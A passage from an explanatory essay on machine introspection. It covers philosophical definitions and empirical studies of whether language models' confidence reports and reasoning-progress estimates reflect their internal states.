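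For Shoemaker, being in a mental state directly produces the belief that one is in it, so there is no step at which one could pick the wrong person. Zakharova relies on a different account, from Gareth Evans, on which the immunity comes from the kind of information used. The sense of where one's limbs are, for instance, normally carries information only about one's own body. Evans imagined a person whose brain was connected to somebody else's body and who would mistake that body's movements for their own. He held that this person would have something that only resembled the sense of one's own body.

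Zakharova then imagines asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and to judge from its style whether they felt confident or anxious while writing. They may well be right, and anxiety may have caused the muddled writing they notice. But this is not introspection, because they could judge a stranger's paragraph in the same way. The same is true of a model that infers its sampling temperature from its own text. This inference leaves open whether the text, and so the temperature, was the model's own or another system's.

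This is a good argument about reports that rest on text, but it is less convincing for reports that draw on hidden states. In normal use, a model's attention reaches only hidden states from its own run, so the information can't come from another system, which is roughly what Evans required. But an experimenter can interfere. Lindsey's injections made Claude more likely to claim as its own a word that he had written for it, much as a person with the rewired brain would claim somebody else's movements. A defender of the model could reply, as Evans did, that tampering shows little about the normal case.

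Gemma's error detection works on anyone's answers, so its internal state may represent only that an answer looks wrong, leaving the model to work out from the conversation who gave it. If so, "I am 80% sure" is a judgement about the answer, phrased as a statement about the model itself.

Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true. If that counts as introspection in people, a model's report can still be introspective even if the model reached it by evaluating the answer.

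### Self-monitoring and the progress bar

An installer copying 500 files keeps a count, and after 340 files its progress bar shows 68%. Nobody thinks that the installer introspects, even though its report is correct, the count caused the report, and the installer also uses the count to enable the "Finish" button at 500.

Zakharova's third challenge is that the lightweight account would count many systems as introspective. Her example is a smart heating system whose thermostats share their readings, adjust the temperature of each room and send updates to the owner's phone. Human bodies also monitor and regulate themselves without introspection, for instance when they sweat.

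Zakharova aims this challenge mainly at the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish. They hold that a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control what it is doing. They could reply that a room's temperature is not a mental state. She answers that they don't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so a heating system could monitor its states the same way a mind does. If the thermostats' states happened to match a person's mental states, she says, that person could "introspect" by checking the readouts.

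That last step goes too far. Kammerer and Frankish explicitly exclude a scientist who learns about their own mind from brain scans, and someone who reads a thermostat is in much the same position. But Zakharova is right that their account depends heavily on the word "mental". If the only difference between an installer and an introspecting mind is that the mind monitors mental states, we need to know which of a language model's states are mental, and that question is just as controversial.

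Singh and colleagues suggest another way to make this distinction, borrowed from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions. The installer uses its count but has no description of it, such as one saying that the count might be out of date. A model that merely turned a hidden state into the word "80%" would be like the installer. A model that represented the same state as an unreliable estimate, and checked its work as a result, would be closer to the reflective program.

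### Rival definitions

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They don't require the model to have direct access to that state, because some philosophers think people also learn about their own minds largely by reasoning about themselves as they would about others.

Their example of the sampling temperature shows how little this asks for. The temperature, T, changes the odds with which the software picks each word:

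probability at temperature T ∝ (probability at temperature 1)^(1/T)

Two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 94% and 6% at 0.5, and about 72% and 28% at 1.5. Text therefore gets more surprising as the temperature rises.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it had none, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". Both answers meet the definition because the temperature had shaped the sentences. Other attempts were less accurate, but Comșa and Shanahan meant the examples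 to clarify a concept rather than measure an ability.

Song and colleagues object with an example about body temperature. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person correctly reports a fever. Their body's state caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that no outsider could do as well with the same amount of computation.

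They also repeated the temperature test on four newer models, at 21 settings from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. The models' reports therefore also fall short of Comșa and Shanahan's standard of accuracy.

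Temperature is a hard test, however. Shiller has pointed out that, to detect the setting by introspection, a model would have to compare the chosen words with its own final probabilities, which it can't access directly. A model could fail at this and still report its confidence well. Requiring privileged access also doesn't rule out machine introspection in advance. Lederman and Mahowald, who both worked on the reply to Comșa and Shanahan, later accepted Lindsey's injection experiments as a demonstration of privileged access.

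Christopher Ackerman, who tested models with delegation games, uses a stricter definition. He says a system introspects if it can internally form and use a state in which a subject ("I") truthfully has an attitude ("am sure") towards one of its own cognitive states ("that the capital is Canberra"). The system must construct this state on the spot, not recall a stored sentence about itself.

Ackerman also assumed at first that the system must do all this without producing any output, which for a language model means within a single run of the network. He imagines someone who is asked whether they know where a dish is, says it is in the cupboard, and only then realises that they knew. That person learned that they knew from their own answer. A reader objected that this limit would exclude many legitimate cases, since human introspection can take much longer than a single run allows. Ackerman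 now leans towards dropping the limit.

The table applies four of these definitions to the installer and to a model's confidence report.

| What introspection requires | The progress bar | "I am 80% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate report with a causal link to the state | Meets it | Meets it if an internal estimate of about 80% produced the number |
| Mental states that the system represents and can use to control its behaviour | Meets it only if a file count is a mental state | Meets it only if the model's estimate is a mental state |
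| More reliable access than an outsider could get with the same computation | Meets it, unless the definition leaves out simple states | Meets it if the number beats an equally cheap outside estimate |
| An internal, self-referring state that the system can use | Fails | Meets it only if the state represents the model as being sure, and not just the answer as right |

Surprisingly, the progress bar seems to meet the requirement of privileged access. An outsider could work out the progress by listing the files in the folder and finding out how many there should be, but this takes more work than looking up a stored count. Song and colleagues anticipate such cases. They say that a model with a shortcut to the value of one of its neurons would not intuitively be introspecting, and that one could amend the definition to exclude such low-level states. That amendment would exclude the progress bar,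 but the requirement of privileged access alone would not.

Only Ackerman's definition excludes the bar without further argument, but it is the hardest to test. His delegation games show whether a model can use information about what it knows, but not whether that information takes the form "I am unsure" or "this question is hard".

### Would training produce introspection?

A model could have learned to introspect only in training, and in an earlier essay Shiller argued that training does little to encourage it. Developers first train a model to predict text written by people or by other models. Examining its own activations would help it do this only if they resembled what happened inside the writer. Next, developers train it to give replies that people like, which mainly requires knowledge of people. Finally, they reward it for correct code and proofs. Noticing that an approach is failing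 could help here, but Shiller thinks a model could do that by rereading its work, the same way it would check someone else's.

Even a useful form of introspection might stay narrow. Shiller draws a comparison with an early animal that only needed to tell day from night, and so had no reason to evolve colour vision. A model might also fail to use the ability when it writes "I", because in nearly all of its training text "I" refers to somebody else. A model continuing a Reddit thread has no reason to describe its own internal states in a user's comment, and Shiller sees no obvious reason for it to treat the assistant's replies differently.

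Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, take the opposite view, that language models may introspect and may even do so better than people. The first objection they discuss, which is close to Shiller's, is that the training data contain no direct route to self-knowledge.

Shiller's argument is weakest for confidence. People often correct wrong answers, so a model that can recognise a likely mistake should be better at predicting what comes next. The same skill would help it give truthful replies and find errors in a proof. Shiller accepts that a sense of uncertainty could be useful, but says it doesn't require anything as robust as introspection. We might then expect roughly what the experiments on Gemma found. The model could evaluate answers, but it showed no clear signs of a general ability to observe its own processing.

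### Disputes about words and disputes about evidence

Some of these disagreements are about words. Comșa and Shanahan agree with Song and colleagues that a model can judge its temperature only from the style of its text, but the two groups differ over whether to call that introspection. Calling it introspection doesn't make a report of temperature more trustworthy. Someone deciding which of a model's answers to check can also ignore whether the model is a persistent subject. That question matters to someone who treats the reports as evidence of consciousness, and *Missing the Subject* warns that lightweight introspection may not support that inference.

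Other disagreements affect how much to rely on a report. If no internal state caused the "80%", the number may reflect only how people in the training text talk about similar questions. If an internal state caused it but the model has no privileged access to that state, a second model reading the same answer should do about as well, and the user could ask that one instead. If the model does have privileged access, its report adds information the second model can't supply, so it makes sense to use both.

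Shiller says that introspective abilities may be narrow. If each kind of report has its own mechanism, a model could report its confidence accurately and its progress inaccurately. If a model instead had a general ability to observe its own processing, accurate confidence reports would be some reason to trust its progress reports too.

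## What confidence in an answer tracks

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and gives that answer every time. Its reported confidence should be low if that confidence tracks whether the answer is correct, and high if it tracks how consistently the model gives the answer. A model that habitually sounds sure would also report high confidence here, but it would do the same for answers that change when the question is repeated.

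The three views lead to different expectations. If confidence reports draw on an internal evaluation, they should track something particular to the model, such as the consistency of its answers, even on unfamiliar subjects. If they are inferences any reader could make, they should track how hard a question looks and be accurate mainly on the kinds of questions whose difficulty the model has learned. If models have nothing to introspect, no firm prediction follows, because a report can be accurate without being introspective. But if a model gives a confidence number only as part of playing a helpful assistant, the number would probably be high whatever the answer.

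### Confidence before and after an answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of confidence. P(True), described earlier, applies to an existing answer and resembles a person's final confidence. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. It resembles the feeling of knowing. If seven out of ten sampled answers to a question are right, the model's P(IK) for that question should be about 0.7.

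Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on top of the model to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. After training on trivia, its predictions partly distinguished the mathematics and programming questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. Because the model might only be learning how hard questions are in general, the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is slight evidence that a model has information about itself that an outsider would lack.

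### How well calibrated current models are

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked for an answer and a probability. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

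Part of a good Brier score comes from being right often. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right, so reporting 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its reported confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Some of that difference could come from recognising the unanswerable questions, which any reader could do.

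Two models with the same accuracy can also state quite different levels of confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 34 questions about charts, each in three variants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both got 97.1% right, but their stated confidence averaged 97.9 and 89.3, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 on average but got only 84.3% right. A model that habitually states 98 would look almost perfectly calibrated on an easy test, as GPT-5.6-sol does here. On 41 harder questions about a folder of financial documents, GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy was 82.9% even when the folder held only the relevant files. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence on these questions whether they were right or wrong.

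Forecasts made before the work starts can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it would more likely than not settle in one or two sessions, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. Khaitan and colleagues excluded conjectures that had already been settled or had faulty statements, which left 87. The forecasts implied about 54 successes, but the model had nine.

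| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who worked only on those rated at 75% or more would have found four solutions among 17 problems, compared with five among the other 70. The ranking is less certain than it looks because some of the solutions shared an argument. Part of the overconfidence may come from the study's design. The model chose problems that it rated above 50%, and such a list will contain many that it happened to overrate, even if its errors over all problems average out to zero. But this could hardly explain a gap between 62% and 10%. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly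 mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

A habit of always sounding sure cannot explain the better results, because it would not rank some answers above others. But none of these figures shows whether confidence tracks an answer's truth or how consistently the model gives it, since a capable model's consistent answers are usually right.

### Consistency in place of truth

Yax and colleagues could separate the two because they measured both for every question. A model assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question. They took the probability of the right option as the model's accuracy on that question, and calculated consistency from how concentrated the probabilities were:

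consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. The table gives three invented examples, each with four options.

| Capital of | Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 97% Paris, 1% for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Australia | 97% Sydney, 1% for each of the others, including Canberra | 0.01 | 0.88 |
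| Palau | 40% Ngerulmud (the right answer), then 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The false belief about Australia is exactly as concentrated as the true one about France, so a report based on consistency would give both answers the same high confidence. It would give much lower confidence to the answer about Palau, which has a fair chance of being right.

Before training, the ten models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training to predict accuracy, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Yax and colleagues asked the models for a percentage before training but read their confidence from a probe afterward.

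On medical questions, the trained confidence of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far higher than the model's accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected by chance, although such errors put the model's accuracy well below that on many questions. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

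The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions were to the training questions. In arithmetic, the models trained on easy additions and harder multiplications, and took a test on easy multiplications. In medicine, the test covered whole specialties missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence went back to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the nearest training questions.

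Consistency is a sensible fallback, because a model that is competent in a subject is usually right when its answers are consistent. Tracking consistency also seems to involve more than copying the output probabilities. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still tracked consistency, but in arithmetic it mostly stopped tracking accuracy. They call tracking consistency first-person metacognition and tracking accuracy third-person, since an observer could learn where a model tends to fail by watching it. The first two views therefore each describe part of what the models learned.

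Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors by introspection, but this may be too pessimistic for judgements made after an answer. The Gemma model described earlier rejected about a third of its wrong answers when it saw them again, and an answer's probability did not predict whether the model would reject it. The model therefore seems to have caught high-probability errors about as often as low-probability ones. A model can check a finished answer against the question, which it cannot do when judging in advance.

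### Readiness to stand by an answer

A confidence report might also express how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its own answer and chose whether to pass it on to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not known about this choice when they rated their confidence.

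Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. This difference alone is only weak evidence that stated confidence tracks something other than correctness. If a model declines every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they are its best estimates of correctness.

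For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). In Google's Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

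Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit. Another possibility is that the rating and the choice share a mistaken estimate of correctness. A model that trusts famous names too much, for example, would rate "Sydney" highly and then commit to it. Its excess trust would predict the choice but not the truth, even though the model was trying to judge correctness both times. Under either explanation, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models' verdicts agree better with their stated confidence than older models' did, but this also measures a model's consistency with itself rather than its correctness.

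### When a model learns new facts

If the feeling of knowing came from direct access to memory, learning a fact should be enough to make someone feel that they know it. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent in models by training seven of them on new facts and measuring how well each predicted which questions it would answer correctly. Answer accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the predictions fell in six.

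| Model | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20%, 22% | 0.519, 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35%, 41% | 0.529, 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39%, 51% | 0.739, 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53%, 60% | 0.724, 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66%, 72% | 0.762, 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68%, 72% | 0.819, 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74%, 76% | 0.672, 0.634 |

Most of the drops are small, and the two smallest models had little ability to begin with. The 3B model's sharp drop is more striking, as is the result of a separate experiment that trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 trivia questions. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, while the AUROC of its judgement fell from 0.70 to 0.46. After training, it classified almost every question as answerable, including the ones it still got wrong.

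Training the models' judgement after teaching them the facts raised AUROC above its original level in all seven models and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But when Fu and colleagues taught a model three batches of facts and trained its judgement only after the first, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754. Retraining the judgement after every batch kept AUROC near 0.80. This looks more like a learned rule for reading cues, which goes out of date when the knowledge behind the cues changes, than a monitor that inspects the model's knowledge. Koriat also explains the human feeling of knowing by cues, but the experiment doesn't show that models use the same ones.

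To find where the judgement forms, Fu and colleagues disrupted the subject of each question, restored the original hidden states one layer at a time, and checked whether the yes-or-no judgement came back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier work on other models had placed the recall of facts about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues infer that the model makes the judgement by evaluating what it knows, and that the judgement is not simply part of recall. That is plausible, but almost any reply would depend on late layers, because the model has to assemble the reply there before writing it. Also, in the one model for which they separated right judgements from wrong ones, the late signal appeared in both.

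In another experiment, Qwen2.5 7B was asked whether it could solve a mathematics problem at successive points in its written solution. As the solution grew longer, the model's probability of "yes" moved closer to 0 or 1. The model became more certain, but not necessarily more accurate. AUROC rose, but it measured prediction of the model's final yes or no rather than whether the solution was correct. Some convergence is inevitable when cases are grouped by that final answer.

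### Inflated numbers and better probes

Small models often have more information about their answers than their reports convey. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia questions with measurements of its internal states. The model gave a near-maximum rating to 97.7% of its answers, of which 57% were right.

| Source of the confidence estimate | AUROC |
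|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
| Spread of the probabilities for the answer's first token | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.805 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.837 |

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 answers labelled right or wrong, while the model had no such training before it gave its ratings. A probe can also learn which topics the model is bad at, so its score does not mean that the model contains a finished estimate and fails to report it. But token probabilities needed no training on labels and still did much better than the stated confidence, so the weak reports cannot be due only to a lack of information.

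Something may be pushing the numbers up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for it in two models with about 3 billion parameters, which answered a factual question and then rated the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they replaced it with the right one and left the rest of the prompt alone. They then selected the cases in which a high rating fell sharply. To measure the model's leaning towards high ratings, they used the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities:

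leaning = average score for the ratings 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score for 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

They estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the change in this leaning. In the Qwen model, the top 3,000 of 527,743 connections reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and cutting them removed about three-quarters of the leaning. The parts that mattered were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

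Steering these parts lowered Qwen's calibration error on one set of trivia from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing their output with a fixed average lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. This brought overall confidence much closer to accuracy, but it did not necessarily make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right a fifth of the time and always reports 20% confidence has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16.

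The circuit may carry the model's belief to the confidence rating, rather than just make the model sound sure. Zhao and colleagues found it using cases where the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one, so the high ratings could express firm false beliefs, like the one about Sydney. Testing the circuit on right answers in which the model is equally confident would help distinguish these two explanations.

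### What calibration rewards teach

Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so the model has no reason to state it honestly. A Brier reward subtracts a penalty for the gap between the two. With y as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p as the stated confidence:

reward = y − (p − y)²

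If the answer has a probability q of being right, the average reward works out as:

expected reward = q² − (p − q)²

The model scores highest on average when its stated confidence, p, equals q, the chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, saying 60% scores 0.36 on average and saying 99% scores about 0.21. When p = q, the average score is q², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, y, only the penalty would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

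The reward cannot make a model separate answers that produce the same internal signal. Suppose 100 answers produce the same signal and 90 of them are right. The best available report is 90% for all 100, including the ten errors. The model is then perfectly calibrated on this group, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Yax and colleagues trained their models with a similar squared-error penalty, and the models still gave high confidence to consistent errors on unfamiliar topics.

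Cacioli took a simpler approach and trained the small Gemma model to copy target ratings. The targets ranged from 5%, when none of ten sampled answers to a question was right, to 95%, when all ten were. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but the targets measure accuracy, because counting right answers requires an answer key. The first attempt left out every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong. This removed nearly all of the low targets, and the AUROC of the model's reports fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

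A second attempt, which was not in the original plan, kept those questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new trivia. The same training with shuffled targets gave 0.501, so the improvement did not come just from practising the format. The reports were still crude. The model gave 5% confidence for about half of its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for almost all of the rest, of which 77% were right. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. On exam questions from other fields, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, which fits the finding that models learn about their accuracy mostly on questions close to the training data.

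A calibration reward also does not depend on how the model arrives at its stated confidence. A model that memorises its success rate for each topic can receive as much reward as one that evaluates each answer, as long as both separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The difference would show only on new topics or after the model had learned new facts, so a test drawn from the same questions as the training would not reveal it.

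## Whether a model can tell how its reasoning is going

Suppose a model reaches the answer to a problem after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, writes "Wait, let me check that", and goes over its work until token 3,000. Its hidden states at token 1,000 may already contain signs that the answer is right. Those signs may or may not affect whether it keeps checking, and if someone asks how the work is going, its reply may reflect neither the signs nor what made it continue. A probe that detects progress is therefore not evidence that the model uses or can report that information.

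A model can also report its progress accurately just by counting tokens. If chains of thought on a type of problem usually run to 4,000 tokens, anyone can estimate at token 3,000 that the work is about three-quarters done. An experiment shows that a model has some further signal of progress only if the model's reports are more accurate than this kind of estimate.

### Progress as a share of the tokens

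Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, adapted a definition from research on search algorithms, where progress is the amount of searching done so far divided by the total by the end. For a chain of thought, they count tokens. After k tokens:

progress = k / (k + expected number of tokens still to come)

Researchers can't calculate the expected number of remaining tokens exactly, so they let the model continue from the same point and count the tokens it adds. Each continuation gives one value for progress.

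Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens. In one continuation, the calculation works out and the model finishes in 500 more, so it was 67% done. In another, it detects an error, starts again and needs 3,000 more, so it was 25% done. The text so far is the same in both cases, and the random choice of later tokens determines which value is correct. If the two continuations are equally likely, the expected remainder is 1,750 tokens, and dividing the tokens written by the expected total gives 36%. Any report between 25% and 67% would be off by 21 percentage points on average.

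To measure this uncertainty, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues took 500 chains from each of three small models on a mathematics benchmark, cut each chain at six points, and sampled eight continuations from every cut. Progress values from the same cut differed from their average by 6.5 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 5.9 for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. A forecaster who knew the distribution of Qwen3-4B's progress values at each cut could therefore predict its progress to within about three points on average.

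This definition captures only one of the three meanings of "on track": how much of the reasoning is done, whether or not the answer is right. The model in the opening example was only 33% done when it found its answer, because it then spent 2,000 tokens checking that answer.

### Reading the share done from hidden states

The researchers collected chains of thought on about 25,000 mathematics questions from each model and divided every chain into ten equal parts. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at a single token, which tenth the token came from. The best probe, on a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its average error was 1.1 tenths, compared with 2.5 for always choosing a middle tenth.

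On chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which the training data left out, the same probe's accuracy fell to 21.2% and its average error rose to 2.0 tenths. A probe that had learned how long chains usually are would get worse in this way, because it would predict too early an end for unusually long chains. But probes often do worse on unfamiliar data, so the drop does not prove that this one relied on length. Its accuracy was still above the 10% expected from random guessing, but that does not show that it used anything besides typical length, because a probe using only that could still place the first few hundred tokens near the start.

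The probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a chain, where a reader could also judge progress easily, because a chain tends to start with a restatement of the problem and end with an answer. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the probes may partly reflect token position and expected length, and do not treat them as conclusive evidence that the models track progress in the reasoning itself.

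### A trained progress bar

The researchers also trained the three models to report progress as they reasoned. They took reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1, added a percentage after each segment to show how much of the chain was complete, and fine-tuned the models on the result. Because the percentages came at fairly regular intervals, a model might learn simply to add a few points to the previous one. To discourage this, the researchers hid a growing share of the earlier percentages in some runs, up to half.

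Qwen3-4B, trained with this hiding, did best, with a mean error of 0.161 on mathematics, or about 16 percentage points. A progress bar stuck at 50% would be off by about 25 points on average. The table compares the models trained with hiding against two simple rules. The first divides the number of tokens so far by the average length of finished chains on the same benchmark. The second extrapolates from the model's previous report. For example, a report of 20% at token 1,000 implies a total of 5,000 tokens, so the rule gives 30% at token 1,500.

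| Mean error on mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own report | 0.281 | 0.218 | 0.162 |
| Average-length rule | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Extrapolation from previous report | 0.291 | 0.220 | 0.168 |

Only Qwen3-4B clearly beats the average-length rule, which has the advantage of using the chains' actual lengths. Qwen3-0.6B does worse than a progress bar fixed at 50%. Extrapolation is nearly as accurate as Qwen3-4B's own reports, but it also benefits from whatever the previous report got right. In a smaller test, deleting all earlier percentages before each new report barely changed Qwen3-4B's error (0.167 without them, 0.175 with them), so the model wasn't just counting up from the last one. The reported percentages also sometimes fell, which would not happen under a fixed counting rule.

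Qwen3-4B's error was about the same, 0.157, on a set of puzzles outside mathematics, but dividing the length so far by the median length for each type of puzzle gave an error of only 0.061. For Qwen3-0.6B, this rule's error was 0.009, so nearly all chains on the same type of puzzle must have been equally long, perhaps because they hit a length limit. Qwen3-4B solved fewer than 2% of these puzzles, so its progress bar mostly showed how close the text was to its end, and hardly ever how close the model was to a solution.

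The evidence for a signal beyond position therefore comes mainly from one 4-billion-parameter model working on mathematics. Even there, the error is several times the roughly three points that seem unavoidable because the continuation is random.

### Signs that an answer will be right

Length is a poor predictor of success. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of correctness in hidden states. They split chains of thought at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. They then trained probes to predict whether each answer was right from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.7. The AUROC for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on competition mathematics, though that test used only 25 problems.

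A probe could also predict whether an answer would be right before it appeared. On one mathematics benchmark, with a Llama-based model, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway through and 79% at its peak. These accuracies are weak evidence, because about 77% of the answers were right and always predicting "right" would have scored about as well. The AUROC of 0.84 at the end of a piece is better evidence, since a constant prediction scores 0.5.

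Even so, the probe may be separating easy problems from hard ones without evaluating the answer. Testing it on right and wrong answers to the same problem would help show whether it is. The probes also did not generalize well to other kinds of reasoning. One trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

To test whether the model used this information well, Zhang and colleagues stopped it at the first answer the probe rated at 90% or more. Accuracy stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use.

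*ChainSearch* (2026) objects that they examined only the last layer, after most of the computation that selects the next token, and never changed the signal to see whether the reasoning changed. The reduction in tokens also doesn't show that the model ignores the signal. The model might use the signal but stop only at a higher level of certainty than the experimenters required. A model trained to get answers right, with no penalty for length, would gain little by stopping early.

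### How late models stop

Many reasoning models end their chain of thought with a special marker, and they stop reasoning when the software picks it. *SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the marker's rank among all possible next tokens. Early in a chain, the rank dropped below 10,000th. It later fluctuated between about 1,000th and 100th as the model worked and checked, then climbed steadily to first.

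On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the researchers also cut chains short at different points and made the models answer. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% of the way through, when the marker typically still ranked around 1,000th. SyncThink ends the reasoning earlier, once the marker's rank reaches a threshold:

threshold = t × e^(−0.8 × entropy)

Here t is the number of tokens written, up to a cap, and entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At token 600, the marker needs to rank in about the top 270 if the entropy is 1, and in the top 54 if it is 3. Across four benchmarks and three models, this method reached 62.0% accuracy with 656 tokens per question, compared with 61.2% and 2,141 tokens for full reasoning.

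The marker's rank is close to the model's own decision to stop, so SyncThink detects a tendency that is already building up. But the threshold also loosens as t grows, so the method uses position as well, and its success does not show how much the rank contributes on its own.

Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, measured a model's confidence during reasoning. Just before each "Wait" in the reasoning, they made the model give a trial answer and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, that is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. When confidence was higher, the trial answer was right more often and the model gained less accuracy by reasoning further. Yet after its confidence first reached 0.95, Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens, and in many cases more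 than 10,000.

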